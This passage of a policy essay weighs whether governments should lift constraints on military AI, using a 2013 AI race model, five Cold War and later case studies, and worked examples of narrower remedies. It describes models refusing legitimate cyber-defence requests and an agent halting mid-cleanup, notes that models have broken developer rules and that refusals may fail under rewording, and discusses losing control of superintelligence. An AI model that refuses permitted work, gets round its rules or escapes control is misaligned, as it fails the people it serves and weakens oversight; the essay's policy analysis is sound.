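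with *s* never going above 1. For two teams with µ and *e* both equal to 1, safety is one half and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, safety falls to one fifth and the risk rises to 80 percent. Extra rivals make things worse because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose recklessness causes the disaster. The benefit of cutting safety stays the same.

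Now suppose that two teams know both capabilities, and that one leads by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could overtake it by dropping to just under 0.3, and would then have almost a 30 percent chance of a working AI instead of none. The leader can prevent this only by dropping to 0.2, because the follower would then have to give up all precautions to get ahead, and would gain nothing. The risk of disaster is then 80 percent. Teams have the most reason to take risks when they know they are close. With a lead of 0.6, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, and the risk is 40 percent. Averaged over every possible lead, the risk is 67 percent, which is higher than when the teams knew nothing.

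The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 42% |

As an exception to the rule about rivals, extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

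These results depend most on the score, *c − s*, which assumes, as premise 2 does, that every precaution slows a team down. If a precaution has no drawback, as with some newer methods of safety training, a team has no reason to drop it. The risk is also much lower in the last row of the table, where µ is 2 and precautions matter less to the outcome.

The model also has a single winner and no second chances. This reasonably describes a race to a decisive technology, if such a technology exists. It fits drones and targeting software badly, because no army wins a war just by fielding them first, and a badly tested weapon often harms its owner before it causes wider harm.

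Enmity matters almost as much. Halving it removes the risk when two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's. Enmity depends partly on belief, so politicians who equate a Chinese victory with catastrophe are making the race more dangerous, unless they are right. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. They also leave out inspections and negotiated limits, although they say that friendlier teams could agree to take more precautions than they would at equilibrium.

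### A race to superintelligence

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues applied this worry to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and described three dangers of racing towards it. One is that a country could lose the race. Another is that it could provoke a war, because states that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes attacked first. Rendall and colleagues are cautious about predicting such an attack, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But they think an attack would become more likely if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

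The third danger is that people lose control of the AI, whichever country builds it. A race leaves less time for alignment research, draws money away from it and makes the two governments less willing to cooperate. It also lets the least cautious developer determine the outcome. If five laboratories each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41 percent.

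Supporters of racing reply that restraint by one side alone may only give the other side the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard precisely because AI is dangerous. He reasoned that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" some of it by slowing down for extra alignment work at the critical moment, while a country that is behind or only just ahead can't slow down without losing.

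Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work. It assumes that China would not attack while the United States pulled ahead, and would then accept American terms or give way to force with tolerable losses. It also assumes that the American government would want to use its lead to improve safety, but the Trump administration had announced a policy of dominance and shown little concern about alignment. Trump's agreement with Xi in November to "do some joint guardrails" came after the paper and weakens this objection a little. Aschenbrenner's plan also needs a lead that lasts long enough to use for safety, which is doubtful when rivals copy advances within months.

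Some forms of restraint don't give up any lead. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to do safety research, alone if necessary, and share the results, since no government gains from a rival losing control of its AI. The objection that restraint hands rivals the lead is much stronger against a one-sided slowdown.

The 2013 model can be used to test that case, although Armstrong and colleagues don't work it out. When µ and *e* equal 1, the two teams that start with safety levels of one half and know neither capability each have a 25 percent chance of ending up with a working AI. If one team moves to complete safety and the other changes nothing, the careful team's chance falls to 12.5 percent, while the risk of disaster falls only from 50 to 44 percent. Supporters of racing are right that, in this case, the careful team gives up half its chance of success and makes the world only slightly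 safer.

But if the other team knows that the careful team will take every precaution, it no longer needs to take as much risk, and its best response is to raise its own safety to about 0.82. The risk of disaster then falls to 12 percent. The careful team wins the race only a third of the time, but because its AI always works, its chance of success rises from 25 to 33 percent. Restraint by one team works in this example only if the other team believes in it and adjusts. A rival is unlikely to believe a promise that only the laboratory making it can check.

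## How similar arguments fared before AI

Governments argued about dropping constraints on weapons long before AI, and the archives on some of those weapons are now open. The five cases below each cover what threat people claimed, whether it was real, what disadvantages the constraint brought, and what happened when a government kept or dropped it. The cases don't all favour critics of the argument. In one, the rival cheated for two decades, and in another, the threat is just across the border.

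### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets were opening a dangerous lead in missiles, and Senator John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. The constraint was President Eisenhower's limit on military spending rather than a safety rule, so the case is mainly useful for testing premise 1, the claim about what the rival has.

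In 1968 Howard Stoertz, an intelligence official, wrote a paper reviewing the forecasts. The paper is now part of the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500, as a possibility | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers, as the probable figure | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | That month |

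Even the last figure was too high. According to a later American estimate, published by the State Department, the Soviets had deployed their first type of ICBM on only four launchers, apart from those at the test range. The February 1960 forecast was therefore 35 to 50 times too high.

Monitoring Soviet test flights gave the forecasters good evidence about the missile itself, but they had almost none about how many the Soviets were making. They reasoned, correctly, that a lack of evidence didn't prove a lack of missiles, since American intelligence could not see most of the country. They then based their estimates on what they expected from a government that could build a large force and had every reason to want one. Stoertz thought the Soviets had in fact decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better model.

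In a draft briefing from February 1961, Sherman Kent, one of the people in charge of the forecasts, said the evidence on numbers was so fragmentary that the analysts would have preferred to give none. They gave numbers anyway because the threat was so serious and defence planners needed something to work with.

People used the missile estimates selectively. Greg Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, points out that politicians compared the missiles the Soviets could build with those the United States planned to build. The Air Force, which stood to gain from a bigger missile programme, consistently gave higher estimates than the CIA, and Kennedy preferred the Air Force's. The Army often dissented with lower estimates. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, helped the hawks by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".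 When his son asked at the time why he exaggerated, he said the important thing was that Americans believed in Soviet power.

The people who worried had good reason to. American bombers sat on unprotected bases, where a fairly small number of missiles might have destroyed them, and underestimating the threat could have been disastrous. Some of the responses made sense however many missiles there were. For example, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, kept a growing share of them ready to take off within 15 minutes.

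But the United States had kept its lead under Eisenhower's limit. Thielmann reports that the first American ICBM became operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one, and that the Soviets never had more ICBMs deployed than the United States during the supposed gap. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day dates the definitive proof of the American lead to a satellite mission in late 1961. Kennedy's officials had begun to back away from the claim of a gap within weeks of taking office, but the administration still expanded the missile force, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. Many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for being so far behind.

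### From civilian custody to coded locks

Fear of a Soviet attack led the United States to remove a safeguard in these years. At first, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the nuclear cores of American atomic bombs, and the armed forces kept only the non-nuclear parts. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, defence officials asked President Truman for custody of the weapons. Truman refused (Burr, 2020, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*).

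The refusal didn't last long. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history written for the Defense Department, says that the government relaxed civilian custody "with surprising speed" as operational needs and the Soviet threat grew. By the end of Eisenhower's presidency, the armed forces held about 90 percent of the weapons, according to *The President and the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2016). This was partly because newer designs sealed the core inside the weapon. Eisenhower also secretly allowed some commanders to use nuclear weapons if they came under attack and couldn't reach him, though he worried that somebody might do "something foolish down the chain of command".

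The military had a sound reason for this, because a bomber crew that had to collect the core of its bomb from another agency might not get off the ground in time. The danger of this arrangement became visible in December 1960, when members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe. According to an essay carried by Common Dreams (2014), they found German pilots sitting in German aircraft loaded with American atomic bombs, with a single American sentry to stop them taking off. Few of the roughly 3,000 American nuclear weapons in Europe had any kind of lock.

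Engineers at the American weapons laboratories had a remedy called a permissive action link, a coded switch on the weapon's arming line that keeps the weapon from arming without the right number. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered these locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would deliver it. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had estimated that the broadest option would cost about $23 million, or less than $8,000 per weapon if it covered 3,000 weapons.

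### The Joint Chiefs' objection

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, saw no need for change in 1961. According to The President and the Bomb's *Atomic stockpiles memorandum*, State Department officials who read one of the Chiefs' papers that year worried that the military might be badly overestimating its own authority over nuclear weapons. The dispute was about who decides as well as about readiness, as in the quarrel between Anthropic and the Defense Department.

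General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the military case to a closed session of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). He accepted that locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon, but warned that a lock rushed into service could leave American forces "disarmed in effect". In a nuclear war, an explosion might destroy a headquarters or cut its communications, and troops would be left with weapons they could not use. Chet Holifield, the committee's chairman, largely agreed. The committee had helped to start the project, but it wanted locks on weapons that allies might seize, not on those aboard American ships.

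Wiesner had already dealt with part of this in his memorandum to Kennedy. He wrote that the lock was simple enough not to make the weapon less reliable, so the real difficulty was getting the number that opened it to the people who needed it. Any level of command could hold the number. In a crisis, headquarters could release it to the officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the same readiness as before the lock was added.

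That answers the objection if a war gives some warning, but not if the first missiles hit the headquarters before anyone has sent the number. Blair (2014), written by a former missile launch officer, describes once-secret studies which concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and destroy the means of sending launch orders. Lemnitzer's fear was therefore reasonable, and on this point the critics of the locks had better evidence than Kennedy's supporters may have realised.

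Premise 1 would have been false, however. Blair notes that Soviet leaders refused to delegate the authority to launch because it went against their tradition of central control. The dictatorship was stricter than the democracy on this constraint, the reverse of what Robert Work later predicted for AI. This reliance on central command also had a drawback, because the Soviets' fear of losing it led them to build the "dead hand", which automated retaliation.

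### Fifteen years of resistance

*Work Being Done on the Permissive Link*, a 1962 memorandum from the National Security Archive, says that the simplest of the first locks would delay a skilled intruder by only two to four hours. That was still enough to stop one deranged officer or to give American troops time to recover a stolen weapon.

Kennedy's order applied only to NATO weapons, and for years the Air Force and the Navy kept locks off the weapons in their sole custody. One Air Force general argued that a saboteur who understood the locks could use them to disable the whole Minuteman force. Unlike Lemnitzer, who objected to delay, the general was objecting to a new way for the weapons to fail. The Defense Department's fear that Anthropic could switch off Claude in wartime is the same kind of objection. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) put off any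 decision until a feasibility study was ready.

The Navy had a better argument, which Admiral Holland, who worked on nuclear warfare for the Navy in the early 1960s, gives in a letter to the Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide*. He says that launching a submarine's missiles required so many people that no small group could do it alone. An enemy is also unlikely to capture a submarine, and sending it a code under water is hard. The Navy eventually accepted a compromise. The keys for launching a Trident missile are in a safe, and the crew has to receive the combination by radio. If Washington no longer exists, a crew with hours to spare can cut the safe open with a blowtorch, which a lone officer couldn't do unnoticed.

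The best-known story about the locks is that the Air Force set the launch code of every Minuteman missile to eight zeros so that the code would never hinder a launch. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Air Force denied this, telling Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman. Blair, who had made the claim, responded with documents (Blair 2015). According to a 1973 manual, the code switches stay at 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist from that period has no step for entering anything else. Blair adds that he and other crew members remember leaving the zeros in place.

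Where the code was kept matters more than the dispute about its digits. Blair quotes the Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977, which describes a plan to remove the enabling code from the launch centres and send it with the launch order instead. Before then, the crew had what it needed to enable the missiles, so the lock could pass an inspection without constraining anyone.

### Whether the locks reduced readiness

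Nobody has fought a nuclear war since the locks were installed, so nobody knows whether a code would have arrived in time. In peacetime, the locks seem to have helped the armed forces at least as much as they hindered them. The National Security Archive notes that Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way. The locks let them send the weapons where the commanders wanted them.

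The 1977 change also had a practical motive. The Air Force wanted to save money by using fewer missile crews, which meant letting one of the two people on duty sleep. Requiring two people to watch each other was expensive, and a code held elsewhere provided much of the same protection. Military planners had seen only drawbacks in the lock and had overlooked the other constraints it could replace.

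Leaving weapons unlocked was also risky. In 1974, when two NATO members were fighting each other, evidently Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, the US defense secretary learned that many of the tactical nuclear weapons in Europe still had no coded locks, and that some local commanders wanted the weapons. Nothing happened, but Congress had worried about this situation 14 years earlier.

### Biological weapons after 1969

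On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work on them to defensive measures such as vaccines. By 1973 the United States had destroyed its stockpile. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, opened for signature in 1972, and the Soviet Union signed it at once.

Jonathan Tucker's history of the US decision to renounce biological weapons, *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), shows that the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep some ability to make them. Their argument was serious. The Soviet Union had its own programme, and the coming convention would have no inspections, so a country that gave up the weapons would have to rely on its rival's word.

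The Soviet biological weapons programme is one of the strongest examples of an adversary exploiting American restraint. The Soviet government had promised to give up such weapons, but from about 1973 it expanded its programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes work on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and a workforce of perhaps 60,000 people at the programme's height. Western governments had suspicions, but they learned the scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

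It is much harder to show that the United States was worse off for keeping its promise. Nixon's advisers thought germs were poor weapons for a country with a nuclear arsenal, because they act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the wrong people. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons. An American stock of anthrax would have added little to that threat, and it would not have protected Americans from Soviet smallpox. The renunciation still allowed vaccines and detectors, which could protect them.

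The United States did neglect those defences. In the 1991 Gulf War, the army feared that Iraq had anthrax weapons but vaccinated only about 150,000 of the roughly 700,000 Americans it sent. The remedy was to buy more vaccine, though a critic may be right that the treaty had made the government complacent and that a country still building such weapons would have taken the danger more seriously.

The United States also had its own reason to stop developing biological weapons. They are cheap compared with nuclear weapons, so American research would have shown poorer countries how to get a weapon of mass destruction. The country with the most to lose from the spread of a technology gains little from perfecting it, even if its main rival keeps developing it.

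The Soviet Union ignored the rules on biological weapons, and its programme harmed the country itself. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people downwind died. The programme also took scientists and money that a struggling economy needed, and its weapons gave the Soviet Union no visible advantage in any crisis.

Mistrust kept the Soviet biological weapons program going. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the Americans were lying too. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he visited the former American sites and found no offensive work. Keeping a promise doesn't restrain a rival who doesn't believe it, as the race model in the last section also predicts.

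This case is a strong argument against the claim that a country must cheat if its rival does, but it doesn't show that restraint is always safe. The United States could safely give up one weapon because its nuclear weapons deterred the same attack.

### Landmines on Russia's borders

Russia's neighbours have recently dropped a ban on anti-personnel mines for the same reason given for less constrained AI, which is that an adversary doesn't observe the same limits. The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans these mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Russia never joined the treaty and has used such mines on a large scale in Ukraine. The United States hasn't joined either.

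In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving, because the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Finland followed in April. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February.

The military case for anti-personnel mines is that a small army can't guard all of a long border, and Finland's border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometres long. Mines slow an attacker down and push its vehicles onto routes that artillery already covers. The Ottawa Treaty bans anti-personnel mines but allows anti-vehicle mines, which enemy engineers can walk up to and remove. Laying anti-personnel mines among them makes that slow and dangerous. Russia's minefields, which mixed the two types, did much to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023.

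Withdrawal from the treaty takes effect six months after notice, but a country that is at war by then stays bound until the war ends. A government that thinks it might need mines therefore has to give notice at least six months before a war starts.

Critics reply that mines mostly hurt civilians, often years after being laid. The Landmine Monitor, a yearly count by campaigners, recorded at least 5,757 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2023. Civilians made up 84 percent of those whose status was known. Critics also doubt that mines have enough military value to justify this harm. A 1996 study for the International Committee of the Red Cross looked at 26 conflicts and found that anti-personnel mines had not decided any of them.

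That test is too demanding, because Estonia needs mines only to delay an attack for a few days while its allies arrive, not to win a war. The casualty figures are a poor guide to what Finland would do, since many of the victims live in countries where armed groups scattered mines without maps. Finland would probably fence and record its minefields, and it has a strong incentive to be careful because Finns would bear most of the risk. But a moving front and mines scattered by artillery can defeat careful planning.

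The critics' better argument is that armies have alternatives. The treaty still allows anti-vehicle mines and charges that a soldier sets off by hand after seeing who is there. Those charges keep a person in the decision, but they need a soldier nearby. Drones can now watch and attack engineers who are clearing a path. Norway also borders Russia but chose to stay in the treaty. Norway and the neighbours that left could both be right, because Norway's border with Russia is much shorter and its land is different. If not, either Norway is taking a risk or its neighbours gave up more than they had to.

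The five countries are still parties to an older agreement that restricts how armies may use mines, for example by requiring fences and warning signs around many minefields. It is too soon to say whether leaving the Ottawa treaty made them safer. If Russia never attacks, it will be very hard to tell whether the mines deterred it, as supporters will say, or were unnecessary, as critics will say.

Of the five cases, this one fits the argument best. The rival is plainly less constrained, the lost capability is useful in the war these countries fear, and they have no nuclear weapons of their own. Premise 5 remains in doubt, as does premise 4 to some extent.

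### Rules of engagement in Iraq and Afghanistan

Rules of engagement tell soldiers when they may use force. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes on houses where civilians might be. Many soldiers and politicians complained that the rules protected the Taliban. The insurgents followed no such rules and could hide in a village, knowing that the Americans would hesitate to bomb it.

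Premise 1 was certainly true here, and the restraint did do harm. In September 2009 insurgents ambushed Afghan troops and their American trainers near the village of Ganjgal. Jonathan Landay, a reporter who was with them, wrote that commanders cited the new rules when they rejected repeated calls for artillery. Five Americans died from the fighting. Military investigators mainly blamed negligent leadership at the headquarters that handled the calls, and McChrystal's directive expressly allowed troops to defend themselves when they had no other option.

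Both accounts can be right. Officers who fear punishment for breaking a rule may apply it more strictly than it was written, much as a filter with a wide safety margin blocks harmless questions. General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in 2010, addressed this problem narrowly rather than dropping the rules. He kept the protection of civilians but forbade lower commanders to add restrictions without his approval.

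The casualty figures don't show whether restraint led to more deaths overall. American deaths in Afghanistan rose from about 155 in 2008 to about 500 in 2010, and critics blamed the rules requiring restraint. But the number of American troops roughly tripled in the same period, and many of them moved into areas that the Taliban had controlled.

In *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro used records of the time and place of violent incidents in Iraq from 2004 to 2009 to study how insurgent attacks in a district changed after coalition forces or insurgents killed civilians. Insurgents attacked more after coalition forces killed civilians, and less after they had killed civilians themselves. The likely reason is that people who are angry with one side stop telling it where the other side's fighters and bombs are.

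So the less constrained side also suffered for its conduct, which the argument about hands tied behind one's back leaves out. But insurgents faced no such reaction in Sunni areas, where they had the most support, and the coalition faced none in mixed areas.

In an earlier paper (2010), Condra, Shapiro and two colleagues found a longer-lasting effect in Afghanistan. In a district of average size, a typical incident in which international forces killed or injured civilians led to about six extra violent incidents over the next six weeks. They found no similar long-term effect in Iraq.

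Suppose that a rule prevents ten such incidents, and that one insurgent attack in 20 kills a soldier. The rule then prevents about 60 attacks and saves about three soldiers. It reduces the army's losses overall only if fewer than three soldiers die because help comes too late, and this count leaves out the benefit to civilians. The one-in-20 figure is invented, and the rate would be lower for badly made bombs and higher for well-planned ambushes.

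These studies measure the effect of harming civilians, not the effect of the rules. Nobody randomly assigned strict rules to some districts and loose rules to others, so a rule that blocks many useful strikes and prevents few civilian deaths could still be bad. The finding also comes from wars fought among civilians. In a battle between warships, there are no villagers to inform on anyone, so restraint would not bring this kind of benefit.

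### The five cases compared

| Case | Threat claimed | Was it real? | What the constraint cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | A large Soviet lead in ICBMs | No | No lead lost | The US expanded its force after the gap had vanished |
| Nuclear locks | An attack that cuts off the codes | Possible, never tested | About $23 million for NATO weapons, and some risk in a surprise attack | Locks spread slowly, and made dispersal and smaller crews easier |
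| Biological weapons | A secret Soviet programme | Yes, on a huge scale | Little, because the US had nuclear weapons | The US kept its word with no clear loss |
| Landmines | A Russian invasion | Yes, as a threat | Probably some delay to an attacker | Five states left, with no result yet |
| Rules of engagement | Insurgents who exploit restraint | Yes | Some soldiers' lives, number unknown | Commanders revised the rules, and harm to civilians often led to more attacks |

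Only one of the five threats, the missile gap, was a false alarm, so these cases don't show that officials usually invent the threat. The danger was real in the other four, but whether to drop the constraint also depended on whether the weapon would help against it. American anthrax was no use against Soviet anthrax, while Finnish mines may well be useful against Russian infantry.

There were alternatives to removing a constraint more often than the arguments of the time suggested. Headquarters could release the lock codes early, Nixon kept defensive research, and Petraeus stopped his subordinates from adding restrictions. The people who asked for removal seldom proposed these alternatives.

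Five chosen cases can show patterns like these, but not how often they occur. The rival was in fact less constrained in three of the five, the ones about germs, mines and insurgents. Even in a random sample of all such disputes, three out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. This sample was not random, because famous disputes leave better records than obscure ones.

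A different choice of historical example could easily have favoured the argument more. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the United States dropped its commitment not to sink merchant ships without warning. Its submarines destroyed more than half of the merchant shipping Japan lost, which did much to win the war. Thousands of merchant sailors died as a result, but few historians would call the decision a military failure.

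### Where AI differs

AI is easier to copy than any of these weapons. A spy who stole a warhead design still needed plutonium, but someone who steals a model's parameters has the model itself. This makes removing a constraint harder to undo. The Air Force could fit better locks to the same missiles in 1977, but no government can restore refusals to a model that has leaked without them. A rival may also end up with any unconstrained model a country builds. Easy copying also supports the argument for fewer constraints, because a state that declines to build something can't expect others to hold off for long.

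Military AI is also hard to inspect. By late 1961 satellites could show that the Soviets had no large missile force in Siberia, but they cannot show whether a drone waits for human approval. The Soviets hid their biological weapons programme, which was similarly hard to inspect, for nearly 20 years. Exaggerated fears of an AI gap could therefore last much longer than fears of the missile gap did, and so could an undetected violation.

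Even the owner of an AI model can't fully inspect its restrictions. An engineer can check a weapon's lock by entering a wrong number and seeing whether the weapon arms. But a model may refuse a request in one wording and accept it in another, so a test of its refusals covers only the wordings somebody tried.

The historical cases probably understate the risk that AI will act in ways its owner doesn't expect. Most of the older constraints were there to control people, such as a rogue officer, an ally or a frightened soldier. A missile has no behaviour of its own to restrain, but AI models have broken rules that their developers expected them to follow, so some constraints on AI are there to control the system itself. Anthrax is the closest of the older cases, since it spread wherever the wind took it, and the only known victims of the Soviet leak at Sverdlovsk were Soviet citizens.

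The nuclear cases may also understate how much constraints get in the way. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so combat has never exposed a faulty lock. Armed forces use AI every day, so a bad constraint hinders them every day. That makes complaints louder but also easier to check. Lemnitzer could only imagine what a missing code would do, whereas a commander today can count how many legitimate requests a model refused last week.

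## How governments should handle a request to remove a constraint

When a commander complains that a model refuses legitimate work, an official can ask how many times that happened last week. If the number is high, something needs fixing, but removing the constraint is only one way to fix it. Premise 5 is that no narrower remedy would work, and an official can often check that in a few weeks.

### Five narrower remedies

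A ministry can ask a supplier for a separate version of a model for its own use, such as Claude Gov, while the public version keeps its safeguards. EdgeRunner AI showed that a military model can answer far more military questions with little loss on other tasks. The main drawback is delay. If a supplier releases a new model every four months and needs two months to adapt each one, the ministry is a generation behind the public half the time. A less restricted version is also a target for theft. A special model doesn't help if the obstacle is a usage policy, because the policy is in the contract.

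Verified access suits cyber defence, where the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, so that they could secure their software. OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, offers vetted security professionals models that refuse fewer of their requests.

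Any vetting process will admit some attackers and reject some defenders. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are attackers. A check that catches 95 percent of attackers and wrongly rejects 5 percent of defenders lets in five attackers and turns away 495 defenders. That is far better than letting in all 100 attackers, but five with a powerful model can do a lot of damage, so the supplier still has to log how people use it. The rejected defenders are likely to come from small hospitals and water companies that have no security department to vouch for them. A government team has less trouble passing the check because its ministry can vouch for every member.

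An exception limited by mission and date lets a force drop a constraint for one operation and observe the results. It lapses unless somebody renews it, so its supporters have to keep justifying it. Exceptions for whole categories of attack address much of Emil Michael's complaint that exceptions don't scale, but a force may still need one on the first night of a war. Officials can write it in advance and attach a trigger, such as an attack on a named base. They also have to watch renewals, because repeated renewals turn a temporary exception into a new rule.

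Faster testing addresses the complaint about speed. In an earlier example, it took about 600 realistic trials to show that a system rarely attacks the wrong thing. At ten trials a day, one test range would need 60 days, but six ranges would need only ten, which is within Hegseth's 30-day target. Adding ranges won't speed up every test, though. Testing a drone in winter fog has to wait for winter, and a good opposing team needs time to learn how to fool the system.

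The US government has asked for faster deployment of military AI without funding much of the capacity to test it. Kane and Chaudhry think that many of the barriers the Defense Department removed were overdue to go. But President Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 made assurance, meaning work to keep AI reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars without assigning it to an office or directing any money to it. The department also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that a single test before fielding no longer makes sense for models that change constantly, so the department needs permanent evaluators.

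A second supplier helps if its model refuses different things. If two models each refuse 20 percent of a team's requests and their refusals are unrelated, both will refuse only 4 percent. If they refuse the same requests, the second contract gains nothing. The real figure is probably between 4 and 20 percent, because the leading companies worry about many of the same dangers. Each extra model also needs its own testing.

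The department could also have ended Anthropic's contract or invited new bids instead of calling the company a supply-chain risk, as Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" clause but reportedly negotiated restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and a ban on directing fully autonomous weapons. If those reports are right, the department accepted limits close to the ones it had punished Anthropic for keeping. The contract is secret, so outsiders can't tell how firm OpenAI's terms are.

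All five remedies work better against a supplier's restrictions than against a rule on human approval, because a new model or supplier doesn't restore a jammed radio link.

### Questions to put to a request

An official can turn the premises into six questions.

1. Which constraint is it, who imposed it, and what evidence shows that a rival does without it?
2. In which real task did it get in the way?
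3. How much did the force lose, in hours, missions or lives?
4. Which narrower remedy would recover most of that loss?
5. How many extra failures would removal cause, and how bad would they be?
6. On what date does the permission end, and who reviews the results before then?

If the answer about the rival is weak, the official need not reject the request, but should treat it as an ordinary complaint and set aside the argument about falling behind.

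The second question matters most, because many requests describe a future war instead of a past task, as Michael's missile and drone swarm examples did. Officials can't simply reject hypothetical cases, since it is better to find a fault before a war. But they can ask for an exercise. If a command thinks approval will be too slow against a swarm, it can stage a mock attack and time the people who give approval.

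Supporters of removal can fairly object that these questions put the whole burden on them. A constraint may have stayed in place for years because nobody asked what it prevents. The official should therefore also ask its defenders what it has prevented and how they know. If there have been no incidents, the constraint may be useless or may be the reason there were none. Often the easiest way to find out is to run the system without the constraint in a simulation and count the failures.

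The questions could also become one more barrier, so the time they take should depend on how easily the government can reverse a mistake. Switching off a filter for 40 known analysts takes a day to undo, so a short form and a manager's signature should be enough. Releasing a model's parameters can't be undone, so the questions should take longer. In an emergency, an officer could grant a 72-hour exception and answer the questions afterwards.

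### A cyber-defence team whose model refuses legitimate work

Suppose a government security team of 40 analysts sends a public model 2,000 requests in one month. The model refuses 240 of them, about the rate researchers found when student defenders used 2024 models. A supervisor reads the refused requests and judges 228 of them legitimate. Each of those 228 refusals wastes about 20 minutes, so the team loses about 76 hours that month, roughly half of one analyst's time.

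That is only a nuisance, but the average obscures the most important harm. The log also shows that during one real intrusion, an AI agent stopped halfway through cleaning an infected server, and the attacker had two more hours inside the network.

The official can grant most of this request within days. Criminals can already use models without refusals, so premise 1 is true. The supplier can give the team verified access to a less restricted model, and in a month's trial refusals of legitimate work fall from 228 to 20. The remaining risks are a stolen account and a dishonest analyst. Logging and a second sign-in check reduce both. The permission lasts six months, and the supervisor counts the refusals again before renewing it.

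Removing the refusals for every customer would save the team perhaps another seven hours a month, but it would also give the same help to every attacker with an account. If the supplier offers no verified access, the team can try another company or run an open-weight model on its own computers.

### A command that wants attacks without human approval

Suppose a command flies 400 attack drones a month. It reports that jamming cut the link to 120 of them, and it asks for permission to let its drones choose and attack targets on their own.

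The official first checks the command's claim that the rule prevented 120 attacks. In 90 of those cases, the pilot had already locked on to a target and the guidance software finished the attack, so the rule prevented only 30. Ten of those 30 targets were close enough to attack with a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, leaving 20 that the command could not have attacked this way.

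Suppose a drone that chooses its own targets attacks the wrong thing 5 percent of the time, and a pilot does so 1 percent of the time.

| Policy | Attacks | Wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval for all, with some fibre-optic drones | 380 | About 4 |
| Drones choose only after losing the link | 400 | About 5 |
| Drones choose every target | 400 | 20 |

The broad request and the narrow exception recover the same 20 attacks, but the broad request adds about 16 wrongful attacks, compared with about one for the narrow exception. If the machine chose better than the pilots, the comparison would favor the broad request, and the official should let the machine choose more often.

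The request depends on an error rate below 5 percent, which the command has to demonstrate. That takes about 60 trials without a mistake, and the result holds only for the kind of place where the trials happened.

*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) cites a report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. If the report is right, it strengthens premise 1 for Russia and gives Ukraine a reason to be careful about premise 4.

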